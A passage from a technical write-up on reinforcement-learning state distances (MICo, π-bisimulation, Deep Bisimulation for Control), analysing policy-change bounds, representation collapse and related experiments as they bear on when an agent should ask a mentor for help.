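The MICo paper criticizes the original metric for missing such gaps in value. This is a serious flaw in a distance meant to predict the rewards of a fixed policy. It matters less for deciding whether to ask for help, because an agent that knows what each action does in one state can change its choice in the other.

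An agent with a mentor can also easily correct the mistake of treating a familiar state as new. If it knows s′ and then reaches s, it asks once, and the mentor answers b. Once the agent takes b in both states, the distance between them is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask again.

### Comparing one action at a time

All of these errors come from averaging over actions before comparing states. A state-action distance avoids this by comparing a particular first action in one state with a particular first action in another. Liao and colleagues write one out:

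D^π((x, u), (y, v)) = |r(x, u) − r(y, v)| + γ Σ_x′ Σ_y′ P(x′ | x, u) P(y′ | y, v) D^π(x′, y′)

D^π(x, y) = Σ_u Σ_v π(u | x) π(v | y) D^π((x, u), (y, v))

The first equation adds the gap in immediate reward to the discounted average distance between independently drawn next states. The second averages over the actions π would take in two states to get the distance between them. This average is the ordinary MICo distance if π is deterministic, and the distance Kastner derived for sampled rewards if π is stochastic.

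Another way to see this definition is to treat each state-action pair as a single state. Under a fixed policy, the pairs form a Markov chain. From (x, u), the agent receives r(x, u), moves to a next state x′, and draws its next action from π. The value of a pair in this chain is Q^π(x, u), and D^π is the MICo distance of the chain. MICo's guarantee for values therefore becomes a guarantee for action values:

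|Q^π(x, u) − Q^π(y, v)| ≤ D^π((x, u), (y, v))

In the small example, the D^π distance between b in s and b in t is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The distances between all the actions of s and t are as follows.

| | a in t | b in t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a in s | 0 | 5 |
| b in s | 5 | 10 |

These numbers are the same for every e, because after the first action the agent is in L, G or H, where both actions do the same thing. The MICo distance between s and t is a weighted average of these numbers. At e = 0.01, two independent draws from the policy both give b once in 10,000 times, so the entry of 10 contributes 0.001 to the total of 0.1. Nearly all the rest comes from the two entries of 5.

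The state-action distance also resolves the other cases. The distance between taking b in s and taking b in its copy s′ is 0, whatever π does in either state. The distance between taking b in s and taking b in w is 5, but the distance between taking b in s and taking a in w is 0, so an agent could use these distances to find out that the action labels are swapped.

However, only the first action can differ from π's choice, and the comparison follows π after that. For example, let every action in two earlier states, s₀ and t₀, give a reward of 0.5 and lead to s and t respectively. While π always takes a, the distance between any action in s₀ and any action in t₀ is 0.9 × 0 = 0. If the agent later switches to b in both s and t, the distance becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9. The state-action distance can therefore reveal the danger of an untried action in the current state, but not of one that the agent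 would take a step later under a new policy. Liao and colleagues compare D^π with their own distance, which does not depend on a policy.

### The data a state-action distance needs

An agent can learn D^π from pairs of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Suppose action u in x gave a reward r and led to x′, while action v in y gave a reward q and led to y′. The agent draws an action u′ from π in x′ and an action v′ from π in y′, and updates its table by

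D((x, u), (y, v)) ← (1 − α) D((x, u), (y, v)) + α ( |r − q| + γ D((x′, u′), (y′, v′)) )

Learning the distance only requires looking up the table entry for u′ and v′, not carrying them out. The recorded actions can come from an old policy, random exploration or the mentor, even though the distance describes π. Liao and colleagues train their distance on the same kind of data, taken from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past transitions.

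This version also makes rewards depend only on the state, because it treats each state-action pair as a single state. Learning MICo from samples requires this condition, which the small example violated.

Distances between state-action pairs require a larger table than distances between states. A problem with 100 states and 10 actions has 1,000 state-action pairs, so the table has a million entries instead of 10,000. Convergence also requires the agent to keep updating every entry, so it needs data on every action in every state.

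The agent lacks data on untried actions. To learn that b in t is 10 away from b in s, it needs a record of someone taking b in t, and if the agent takes b there itself, it enters H. Watching the mentor won't provide this record, because a competent mentor takes a in t. A simulator could provide it safely if it modelled b correctly. A neural network can make an estimate without any data on b in t, but only by generalizing from other inputs. If the network represents t and s similarly, it is likely to put b in t close to b in s, which repeats the original mistake.

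Without such data, the entry in the table keeps its starting value. If every entry starts at 0, an untried action looks identical to every known one, and the agent never asks. If every entry starts at 10, the largest possible distance here, the agent asks before every untried action, including b in an exact copy of s, where b would be safe.

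## How far the distance can move when the policy changes

As an agent learns, the distances it has stored describe a policy it no longer follows. If the policy has changed only a little, they may still be roughly right. Kemertas and Jepson proved a limit on how much the π-bisimulation distance between any two states can change for a given change in policy. An agent could use such a limit to decide when to recompute its stored distances. But the limit is informative only for very small policy changes, and switching to a new action in even one state is far too large a change.

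### The bound

Let π be the evaluated policy and π′ the executed one. To measure the change between them, we take the total variation distance between their action probabilities in each state and keep the largest:

τ = max over x of ½ Σ_u |π(u | x) − π′(u | x)|

If π always takes a, and π′ takes b with probability e in both s and t, then τ = e. If π′ always takes b in at least one of those states, then τ = 1, the largest possible value.

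For rewards between 0 and 1, Lemma 3.6 in Kemertas and Jepson's paper states that any two states x and y satisfy

|d^π(x, y) − d^π′(x, y)| ≤ 2c_R / (1 − c_T)² × τ^(1/p)

Here c_R is the distance's weight on the reward gap, and c_T is its weight on the distance between next states. The number p, which is at least 1, is the order of the Wasserstein distance, which raises each distance to the power p, averages over the matching, and takes the p-th root. The earlier sections use c_R = 1, c_T = γ and p = 1, which gives a plain average. With these values the bound is 2τ / (1 − γ)², or 200τ at γ = 0.9.

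### Why it holds

We can follow the proof for c_R = 1, c_T = γ and p = 1. Let Δ be the largest change in distance over all pairs of states. The distance between x and y is a reward gap plus γ times a Wasserstein distance, and both terms can change.

Changing the policy by τ moves at most τ of the probability from some actions to others. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward in each state changes by at most τ, and the gap between two states' average rewards changes by at most 2τ.

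The next-state distributions change too. Each action's transition probabilities stay the same, so moving τ of the probability between actions moves at most τ between next states. No two states are more than 1 / (1 − γ) apart, so the Wasserstein distance between the old and new next-state distributions of x is at most τ / (1 − γ). The same bound holds for y. By the triangle inequality, replacing both distributions changes the Wasserstein distance between x's next-state distribution and y's by at most 2τ / (1 − γ).

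Finally, the Wasserstein distance depends on the distances between next states, which have themselves changed by up to Δ. That adds at most Δ. Putting the parts together,

Δ ≤ 2τ + γ [ 2τ / (1 − γ) + Δ ] = 2τ / (1 − γ) + γΔ

Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives Δ ≤ 2τ / (1 − γ)².

A larger p weakens the result, because moving a probability of τ across the largest distance contributes τ^(1/p) / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a policy change of 0.01 gives a bound of 2 for p = 1 and a useless 20 for p = 2. Some agents use p = 2 anyway, because it has a simple formula when a model predicts next states with Gaussian distributions. Kemertas and Jepson give a slightly tighter version for p above 1, but here it only lowers the bound from 20 to 18.2.

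### The same limit for values

Differences in value obey a bound with the same constant. Since V^π(x) is an average of action values weighted by π's action probabilities, the change in V at x has two sources. One is the new weights. Action values lie between 0 and 1 / (1 − γ), so moving τ of the weight changes the average by at most τ / (1 − γ). The other is that the action values themselves change, by at most γ times the largest change in V at any state. Hence

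max over x of |V^π(x) − V^π′(x)| ≤ τ / (1 − γ)²

Results of this kind are standard. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) uses the same argument for problems with a finite number of steps and obtains a factor that approaches 1 / (1 − γ)² as that number grows. *COBALT* (2026), a paper about training language models to write code, derives a similar bound from a formula for the difference in return between two policies in terms of action values.

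Each state's value can move by at most τ / (1 − γ)², so the difference in value between two states can change by at most 2τ / (1 − γ)². This is the same as the limit for the distance, so the worst-case guarantee for π-bisimulation is no weaker than the one for the value differences it bounds.

### When the bound is informative

With rewards between 0 and 1, every distance lies between 0 and 1 / (1 − γ), so no policy change can move a distance by more than that. The lemma adds something only if 2τ / (1 − γ)² is smaller, which requires

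τ < (1 − γ) / 2

The limit is ((1 − γ) / 2)^p. For p = 1, it is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. For p = 2, it is 0.0025 at γ = 0.9.

Greedy improvement far exceeds these limits, since switching from always taking one action to always taking another gives τ = 1. The bound is then 200, although no distance can exceed 10. In the small example, the distance between s and t rises from 0 to 5 when the agent switches to b in s and keeps a in t.

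For smaller changes, suppose the policy starts to take b with probability e in both s and t. The distance rises from 0 to 10e, while the bound is 200e. Most of the gap arises because the lemma allows for a policy change in every state the agent visits, but in this example only the choice in s and t matters. If we repeat the proof for s and t alone, with the distances between L, G and H held fixed, the bound drops to 2e + 0.9 × 20e = 20e. The remaining factor of two arises because the proof assumes the worst case, in which a switch changes the reward by 1 and leads to a state 10 away from the old one. Switching from a to b changes the reward by only 0.5 and leads to a state 5 away from L.

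In other problems the bound is nearly exact. Take two new states, j and k, with the same discount factor:

| State | Action a | Action b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| j | pays 1, stays in j | pays 0, leads to H |
| k | pays 0, stays in k | pays 1, leads to G |

If the agent always takes a, the distance between j and k is 10. If it takes b with probability 0.001 on each step, the distance falls to about 9.805, a change of 0.195, which is close to the bound of 0.2. The agent faces the same choice on every step here, so even a small probability of b has many chances to take effect. One factor of 1 / (1 − γ) in the lemma reflects how much a single choice can matter, and the other reflects how often that choice can recur. No smaller constant in the bound would be valid for all problems.

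Without discounting, there may be no limit. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) studies a related distance for Markov chains with labels instead of rewards. In one of its examples, arbitrarily small changes in the transition probabilities make the distance jump by ½. The states j and k suggest why. However rarely the agent takes b, it eventually leaves j for H, and only discounting makes a very late departure unimportant.

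An agent with a mentor could apply the lemma by adding 200τ to each stored distance and comparing the sum with its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a stored distance of 0, the agent could keep acting alone while τ is at most 0.0025. This keeps the difference in value under the new policy within the threshold, but it doesn't protect the agent when it tries an action that the policy rarely or never takes.

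### A matching bound for MICo

Kemertas and Jepson state their lemma only for exact Wasserstein distances, which excludes MICo, and there doesn't seem to be a published counterpart for MICo. Their proof does not directly apply to MICo because it relies on the Wasserstein distance between nearly identical next-state distributions being small. MICo draws the two next states independently, so the expected distance between them can be large even when their distributions are identical.

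A small change to the argument avoids the problem. Draw the next state from x once under π and once under π′, in a way that makes the two draws agree as often as possible. They agree with probability at least 1 − τ. If we do the same for y, independently of x, the pair of next states is the same under both policies with probability at least 1 − 2τ. MICo distances lie between 0 and 1 / (1 − γ), so the average distance between next states changes by at most 2τ / (1 − γ) from this source. The reward gap again changes by at most 2τ, and the rest of the calculation is as before:

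|U^π(x, y) − U^π′(x, y)| ≤ 2τ / (1 − γ)²

MICo therefore has the same bound as π-bisimulation, and the bound also applies to self-distances. The reduced MICo distance subtracts half of each state's self-distance, which can also change, so its bound is twice as large, or 400τ at γ = 0.9.

The same method bounds how far the state-action distance D^π can move. The reward for a given first action doesn't depend on the policy, so only later steps contribute, and the bound is 2γτ / (1 − γ)², or 180τ when γ = 0.9. A state-action distance can therefore become outdated almost as quickly as the other two.

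### Small changes in every state

The lemma assumes that the policy change is small in every state the agent could reach from the two states being compared. Popular training methods also limit how much the policy changes, but mainly in states the agent has visited.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, whose theory requires a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities in every state. In practice, TRPO limits the average divergence over visited states, so states the agent has never visited add nothing. Suppose one state accounts for 0.1% of visits, and the policy there changes from taking action a 99% of the time to taking action b 99% of the time. The divergence in that state is about 4.5, but it adds only 0.0045 to the average, while τ is at least 0.98.

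Even a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence in every state would have to be strict. A divergence of κ allows a total variation distance of up to √(κ/2), so a limit of 0.01 allows τ to reach 0.07, above the 0.05 that the lemma requires at γ = 0.9.

For training, the average is often good enough. In the TRPO experiments, performance was similar whether the limit applied to the average or to every state. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) also proves a performance guarantee that uses the squared total variation distance averaged over visited states. An agent's return depends on the states it visits, so a large change in a state it almost never reaches hardly affects the return. The average is less useful for deference, because the agent has to judge a state like t on its first visit, and the distance from s to t depends directly on what the policy does in t.

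Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) controls policy changes more loosely. It compares the new and old probabilities of each sampled action and removes the incentive to push their ratio outside a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. *Stale but Stable* (2026) expresses the total variation distance as half the average absolute deviation of this ratio from 1, weighted by the old policy's action probabilities. If every action in a state had a ratio within 0.2 of 1, the total variation distance there would be at most 0.1. However, PPO checks only sampled actions, and the same paper notes that limiting the ratio for one action does not limit it for the others. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) adds that PPO's clipping does not strictly keep the ratio within the range.

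The identity also requires the old policy to give nonzero probability to every action the new policy takes. If an agent that always took action a starts to take action b with probability e, the ratio for a is 1 − e, and half its deviation from 1 is e/2. The true policy change is e. The other e/2 comes from b, which has no ratio because its old probability was zero.

Agents that choose greedily from learned values can change their policies much faster. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run of DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari games with a neural network, the greedy action changed in about 10% of states after a single training update. One such update gives τ = 1 for the greedy policy. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) explains that an update can also change the network's outputs for states outside its training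 batch, so leaving unfamiliar states out of training is not enough to keep the policy fixed in them.

### Improving the policy in small steps

Kemertas and Jepson used their lemma to design a form of policy iteration that updates the policy cautiously. On each round, the agent

- updates the distances for its current policy with n rounds of the defining equation, starting from the distances it computed for the previous policy
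- merges states that are close together
- estimates the value of its policy on the smaller, merged problem
- finds a greedy policy π_g from these values and mixes it with the current one:

π_new = (1 − α) π + α π_g

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the agent adopts the greedy policy at once. Otherwise, the action probabilities change by at most α in total variation distance in every state, including states the agent has never seen, so the lemma applies with τ no larger than α.

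Smaller steps keep the old distances useful for longer but slow learning. Kemertas and Jepson show that, apart from errors in the values and in the greedy step, each update multiplies the gap to the optimal value by at most 1 − α(1 − γ). The table gives the consequences at γ = 0.9.

| Step size α | Bound on the change in a distance after one update | Updates before the bound on a stored distance becomes uninformative | Updates that guarantee halving the gap to the optimal value |
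| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 7 |
| 1/64 | 3.1 | 3 | 444 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 5 | 693 |
| 0.00028 | 0.056 | about 180 | about 25,000 |

The last row is the largest step size that their main theorem allows for n = 28 and p = 1. The theorem limits how far the agent's policy can fall short of the optimal one in the long run. It requires

α ≤ ½ (1 − γ) [ 1 − (1 + γ) γ^n / (1 − γ) ]

At γ = 0.9, the expression in square brackets is positive only when n is at least 28, and at n = 28 it is 0.0056. With n = 32 rounds, the theorem allows steps of about 0.017, slightly more than 1/64. As n grows, the largest allowed step approaches (1 − γ) / 2 = 0.05.

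The tiny step size comes from a loose estimate in the proof. Each round of the defining equation shrinks the error in the distances by a factor of γ. After an update, the old distances differ from the correct new ones by at most their previous error plus the 2α / (1 − γ)² from the lemma. The error therefore settles at or below

γ^n / (1 − γ^n) × 2α / (1 − γ)²

With n = 28 and α = 1/64, this is about 0.17. Starting from zero after every update only guarantees an error of at most 0.52. So the lemma supports steps more than 50 times larger than the theorem allows.

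The theorem's performance guarantee is also weak at realistic settings. If the agent merges states up to 0.2 apart, the merging alone adds 360 to the bound on lost value, even though no policy can fall more than 10 short of the optimal one. The theorem shows that small steps reduce one source of error, but its bound is too loose to predict how well the agent will do.

### Full and cautious updates in experiments

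Kemertas and Jepson tested the method on the same kind of 200-state problems they had used for their Sinkhorn distances, with γ = 0.9 and 10 random seeds. In the first problem, one action advances the agent to the next of the 20 classes of equivalent states and the other sends it back to the first class. The agent earns a reward of 1 only when it chooses to advance in the last class, so it has to advance many times in a row before it earns anything. In the second problem, the agent earns rewards along the way, and the other action leaves it in its current class. In both problems, Kemertas and Jepson started with a policy that chose between the two actions at random, and they added noise to each greedy policy to imitate errors in learning.

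Full updates made faster progress at first but were less stable and ended with worse performance. They also never settled on the 20 correct classes, while every setting with α below 1 did. Smaller steps gave distances closer to the actual differences in value, and Kemertas and Jepson attribute the better classes to this. A third set of problems, with ten actions and random slips to other classes, gave similar results.

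The noise may explain part of the difference. If it differs between states of the same class, each full update gives those states different action probabilities, which separates them like s and its copy s′. Small steps average the noise over many updates. The experiments don't distinguish this effect from the benefit of reusing old distances.

The agent can start with larger steps. Kemertas and Jepson also tried a schedule in which update number k had a step size of k^(−0.8), until the steps reached 1/64 after about 180 updates. This schedule balanced speed and stability better than full updates or a constant step size of 1/64. The results were qualitatively the same at γ = 0.99, where the lemma is ten times more restrictive.

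These steps are far larger than the 0.00028 that the theorem allows. A step of 1/64 is about 55 times that limit, and the 0.01 at which another schedule levelled off is about 35 times the limit. Most of the experiments also used a Sinkhorn distance instead of the exact Wasserstein distance that the lemma and the theorem assume. The good results are therefore evidence that caution helps well outside the theorem's conditions, at least in problems of this kind. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar states, because the agent computed its distances from the full table of rewards and transitions for all 200 states.

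The algorithm for Sinkhorn distances also ran up to ten times faster when it started from its previous solution. With few rounds per update, versions that reused old distances still worked, but versions that started from zero each time failed.

The distances started at zero, so early in training they could be smaller than the differences in value they were supposed to bound. They began to exceed those differences within the first 30 updates with one round per update, and after a single update with five rounds. An agent that relied on the distances from the start would treat new states as familiar before it had reason to, and so would fail to ask for help when it had learned the least.

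## What happens when the policy and the distance are learned together

Kemertas and Jepson's agent could recompute its distances because it had the full table of rewards and transitions. An agent that receives camera images has no such table and rarely sees the same image twice. Instead, it trains an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a vector, so that the separation between two vectors approximates the distance between the corresponding states. The networks that estimate values and choose actions usually take these vectors as input, so the policy and the learned distance depend on each other.

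### The MICo loss

Castro and colleagues train the encoder with a loss, a measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the network. Their loss is a version of the sampled MICo update. The agent stores its transitions in a replay buffer, and on each training step it

- draws two stored transitions, one from x with reward r and next state x′, and one from y with reward q and next state y′
- computes a target, |r − q| + γ Ū(x′, y′), where Ū is the distance according to an older copy of the encoder
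- adjusts the current encoder so that its distance U(x, y) moves towards the target

At long intervals, the agent replaces the older copy of the encoder, called the target network, with the current one. The targets stay fixed between replacements, which makes training more stable but slower. Each replacement completes at most one round of applying the defining equation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, distances can be as large as 100, and an agent that starts from distances of zero needs about 460 rounds to guarantee an error below 1. The policy may have changed many times by then.

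Ordinary distances between vectors can't represent MICo's non-zero self-distances, so Castro and colleagues use

U(x, y) = ½ (‖φ(x)‖² + ‖φ(y)‖²) + βθ

where φ(x) is the vector for x, ‖φ(x)‖ is its length, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. A vector makes an angle of zero with itself, so the squared length of φ(x) is the self-distance of x, and βθ is the reduced MICo distance.

The value of β limits how large a reduced distance the network can represent. Castro and colleagues set β to 0.1, and the angle it multiplies is at most π, so the learned reduced distance can never exceed about 0.31. In the small example, G and H are 10 apart and have self-distances of 0, but the network could place them 10 apart only by giving them an average self-distance of at least 9.69. An agent that asks for help when the learned reduced distance exceeds 0.5 would therefore never ask.

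The agent minimizes a weighted sum of the MICo loss and its usual value loss. In experiments from 2021, adding the MICo loss improved the overall scores of five different agents on 60 Atari games. It also helped soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy network and a value network from replayed transitions, on 12 simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. These results show that the MICo loss can help an agent earn more reward. They are weak evidence that the learned distances are accurate, because the value loss shapes the same encoder and the MICo loss had a weight of only 0.00001 with SAC.

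### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which aims to learn the π-bisimulation distance. After each step in the environment, the agent stores the transition, draws a batch from the buffer, and pairs it with a shuffled copy of itself. It then updates SAC's networks, the encoder, and a dynamics model that predicts the next vector from the current vector and an action. The loss for the encoder is

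( ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₁ − |r − q| − γ W₂( P̂(· | φ(x), u), P̂(· | φ(y), v) ) )²

Here ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' coordinates, u and v are the actions stored with the two states, and P̂ is the model's prediction. Because the predictions are Gaussian, the agent can compute the 2-Wasserstein distance W₂ without solving a matching problem.

Training computes the target in the encoder's loss from the current encoder, not an older copy, and treats it as a constant. The value network uses a lagging copy of the encoder, which moves 0.5% of the way towards the current one at each update, so it takes about 200 updates to reflect 63% of a change. Training also adjusts the encoder to reduce errors in the value estimates, so the separation between two vectors is a compromise between matching the distance and predicting values.

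Even without that compromise, the result would not be a π-bisimulation distance. That distance averages over the policy's actions before comparing two states. DBC instead compares the outcomes of one stored action from each state, then averages the comparisons. Suppose an exact copy of s appears against a different background, and b accounts for 10% of the stored actions in each state. The two actions differ in 18% of pairs, and the target for those pairs is 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. The average target is therefore 0.18 × 5 = 0.9, although the π-bisimulation distance is 0.

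In early tests, DBC performed well when the images contained distractions. Zhang and colleagues put natural videos behind the simulated robots, and DBC earned substantially more reward than methods that learn to reconstruct the image. In a highway driving simulation, it drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC.

### Which policy the learned distance describes

Castro and colleagues proved that the sampled update converges when one fixed policy generates all the transitions. A replay buffer violates this condition. DBC's buffer holds the agent's last million transitions, so it can contain actions from every policy the agent followed in that time. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the gaps between theory and practice, because π-bisimulation and MICo distances are for the current policy but the stored rewards come from older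 ones.

If the buffer stopped changing and the network could represent any set of distances, the MICo loss would produce a distance for a mixture of past policies. The agent may never have followed this mixture, which takes each action in a state as often as that action appears in the stored transitions from that state.

In the small example, suppose the buffer contains 100 visits to s, in 10 of which the agent took b, and a few visits to t, always with a. The learned distance between s and t is 5p, where p is the proportion of visits to s in which the agent took b, so it is 0.5. The agent has just switched to b in s and still takes a in t, so the correct distance for its current policy is 5. After 100 more visits to s, with b each time, p is 0.55 and the learned distance is 2.75. With a threshold of 1, the agent would act alone in t before those visits and ask for help after them, even though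 it visited no new state in between.

Other parts of training can also change the score. Old transitions drop out of the buffer, and a new target network changes many targets at once. The value loss also changes the encoder, and any update can move the vector for t even if t is not in the batch. If the agent stores the vector for s and later compares it with a new vector for t, the two come from different versions of the encoder, and the distance between them may be meaningless. The agent therefore has to keep the original images of known states and re-encode them with the current encoder.

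Castro and colleagues say that standard corrections for data from other policies would work for MICo, but their loss doesn't use any. The state-action update described earlier handles old data by drawing the next actions from the current policy. This gives a distance for that policy, but the distance still takes time to adjust after each policy change.

### The assumption of continuous improvement

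Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim about convergence. According to their Theorem 1, if the policy is "continuously improving" while the agent updates its distances, the distances converge to the π-bisimulation distance of an optimal policy.

Zhang and colleagues' proof first uses the policy improvement theorem to show that the policy eventually becomes optimal and stops changing. Castro's earlier result then guarantees convergence for that fixed policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use the usual argument, in which distances start at zero and never shrink from one round to the next, because a distance can fall when the policy changes. For example, the distance between s and its copy s′ falls from 5 to 0 once the policy takes b in both.

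Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, object that assuming the policy improves may be too strong. A neural agent updates its policy by gradient steps, which do not guarantee improvement, and the policy network receives only the encoder's vectors. If the encoder gives two states the same vector, the policy has to behave identically in both, even when they need different actions. A poor distance can therefore stop the policy from improving, but the theorem relies on an improving policy to obtain a good distance.

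The objection is sound. Even without it, the theorem would be of limited use for deference, because it describes the distance after the policy has settled, and an agent needs help most before then.

There may also be more than one distance to converge to. Luo and colleagues show that two images of the same state can be far apart under an optimal policy. Suppose that action a gives a reward of 0.9 now, while b gives 0 now and 1 on the next step, with no further rewards after either. With γ = 0.9, both actions are worth 0.9. If an optimal policy takes a when the image has one background and b when it has another, the π-bisimulation distance between the two images is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. If it takes a in both, the distance is 0.

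Zhang and colleagues add that the closer two states are, the more likely they are to share optimal actions. States s and w from the earlier section are at distance 0 under the optimal policy, but the best action is b in s and a in w.

### When all states look alike

A more serious failure occurs when the agent finds no differences in reward. Lemma 2 of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong bounds the distance between any two states. With the weights used here, the bound is

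d^π(x, y) ≤ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the largest difference between the average rewards of any two states under π. The distance is a discounted total of reward gaps along the best-matched paths from x and y. Each gap is at most D, and D + γD + γ²D + … = D / (1 − γ). If D is 0, all distances are 0. This is called collapse.

The lemma describes the exact distance, and D covers all states, including ones the policy never reaches. In the small example, G and H give different rewards, so D is 1 even if the agent always takes a. But an agent that learns from its own experience has data only on the rewards it has received. If it has always taken a from s and t, every reward in its buffer is 0.5. When all the rewards are equal, even if they aren't zero, an encoder that gives every image the same vector has a loss of exactly zero. The agent then classifies any new state as familiar, so a threshold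 rule never triggers a request for help.

When the distance depends on a single policy, collapse can perpetuate itself. If all states have the same vector, the policy has the same action probabilities in every state, which makes a distant reward harder to find. Without that reward, training doesn't separate the states. The value loss helps little, because states with the same current and future rewards also have the same value. The original metric compares every action, so it avoids this problem when the agent knows what each action does.

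Collapse can also be partial. Lemma 3 in the same paper relates the average distance to the average reward gap. It assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the policy visits states with stable long-run frequencies. If we draw two states independently according to those frequencies,

average distance = average reward gap / (1 − γ)

Moving each state one step forward under the policy leaves the state frequencies unchanged, so the average distance between next states equals the average distance between current ones. If m is this average, averaging the defining equation gives m = average reward gap + γm. For π-bisimulation, this argument also requires each state to have a single next state under the policy. Otherwise the Wasserstein distance can be smaller than the average over independent draws, and the right-hand side is only an upper bound on m. MICo always uses independent draws,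 so the equality holds even when next states are random.

Suppose 1% of the states an agent visits give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Two independently drawn states have different rewards with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, so with γ = 0.9 the average distance is about 0.2 out of a possible 10. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 would usually act alone even if it compared a typical new state with only one typical known state. Adding more known states can only reduce the distance to the nearest one.

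### Sparse rewards in experiments

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tested DBC on Cartpole, a task in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. To make rewards rare, they shrank the range of angles that earns a reward to 1% of its usual size. They also added random numbers to the agent's observations as distractions, and in some runs there were twice as many of these as real measurements.

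DBC performed poorly on this task even without distractions, while plain SAC solved it. With distractions, SAC failed, but a modified version of DBC still succeeded. With a weight of 0.5 on the distance between next states, the measured ratio of average distance to average reward gap settled at the value Lemma 3 predicts.

Here, however, DBC failed because its vectors grew without limit rather than collapsing. The paper calls this problem explosion. It can happen when the dynamics model predicts next vectors that are farther apart than any real ones. The predictions raise the targets, the encoder moves the vectors apart to match, and the model then makes even more extreme predictions.

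The evidence for collapse is less direct. On a noisy version of Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, every method without an added reward for exploration stayed close to zero. These methods included SAC, which doesn't learn a distance, so failure to find the reward is enough to explain the result.

The experiments also included two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a running cheetah and a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, each with and without video backgrounds. The modified version beat DBC in all four settings. DBC made no progress when the task had both sparse rewards and video backgrounds. The modified version was competitive with SAC without the videos and learned slightly faster than SAC with them.

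### What the remedies do to the distance

The simplest modification is to limit the length of each vector. If rewards range from R_min to R_max, no exact distance exceeds (R_max − R_min) / (1 − γ), so Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong restrict vectors and model predictions to a ball of that diameter. In the small example, no vector could be longer than 5. The limit rules out impossible distances without changing the definition of the distance, and it immediately improved performance on Cartpole. It doesn't prevent collapse, because vectors that have all collapsed to a single point can still be within the limit.

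They also tried a smaller weight c on the distance between next states, which reduces the effect of errors in the dynamics model. They report surprisingly strong performance, but a weight below γ weakens the guarantee for values by adding a term of 2(γ − c) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)). With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, this term is 16, which is more than the largest possible difference in value.

One way to counter collapse is to add an intrinsic reward for reaching states where the dynamics model's prediction was wrong. This encourages exploration and creates differences in reward where the task provides none. But the distance then reflects the sum of the two rewards. Suppose one state gives a task reward of 0.5 and no intrinsic reward, while another gives the reverse. If the agent stays in whichever state it starts in, the distance between them is 0 while the rewards keep these values, even though the task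 rewards alone would put them 5 apart. The intrinsic reward also fades as the model improves, so the distance can change even if the policy and the task stay the same.

The last addition is an inverse dynamics loss, which trains the encoder so that another network can predict the agent's action from the encoder's vectors for the states before and after it. This makes the encoder keep information about what the agent can control, even when there is no reward. Two states that are equivalent in reward may therefore have different vectors. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) goes further and defines a distance by what the agent can control, without using rewards.

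The inverse dynamics loss prevents total collapse only if the agent varies its actions. If the agent always takes a, the network can predict a without using the vectors. If it sometimes takes b in s and t, the encoder has to separate L from G and H so that the network can tell the two actions apart. The encoder still doesn't have to separate G from H, or s from t. The loss could therefore stop all the vectors from becoming equal and still leave the agent unable to distinguish lasting high reward from lasting low reward.

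On Mountain Car, the agent succeeded only with both the limit on vector length and the intrinsic reward. Inverse dynamics made learning faster and more stable. These modifications helped the agent find and use rewards, but the experiments did not test whether the resulting distances could identify states where the agent should ask for help.

### A larger test in 2025

Luo and colleagues tested five methods that learn a distance, including DBC, MICo and DBC with the limit on vector length. They compared these with SAC and DeepMDP, which learns no distance but trains its encoder to predict rewards and its own next vector. The study covered 370 combinations of task and distraction from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 12 random seeds for tasks with numerical observations and 5 for tasks with image observations.

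In the main comparison, DBC was consistently the worst method. SimSR, a relative of MICo that uses a dynamics model and gives every vector a length of 1, was best on most tasks with numerical measurements. RAP, which corrects for the effect of random actions on rewards, was best on most tasks with images. SAC and DeepMDP also performed well. The next table gives average returns, out of a possible 1,000, on two of the numerical tasks. The second number in each cell is the return after Luo and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard spread.

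| Method | Walker, run | Finger, turn (hard) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 635 / 535 | 178 / 496 |
| DeepMDP | 348 / 776 | 168 / 926 |
| DBC | 24 / 343 | 98 / 96 |
| DBC with limited vector length | 629 / 760 | 415 / 473 |
| MICo | 456 / 611 | 207 / 335 |
| RAP | 649 / 662 | 111 / 201 |
| SimSR | 761 / 762 | 885 / 917 |

With layer normalization, DeepMDP matched SimSR without learning a distance. In further tests, much of SimSR's success came from its prediction of the next vector. RAP's results also provide little evidence about distances, because Luo and colleagues kept its published setting for β, 0.000001, which they note almost disables distance learning.

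High returns don't show that a distance is accurate, so they also measured how well each encoder ignores distractions. For each observation, they computed the average separation P from observations of the same underlying state with different distractions, and the average separation N from other observations under the same policy. The denoising factor is

(N − P) / (N + P)

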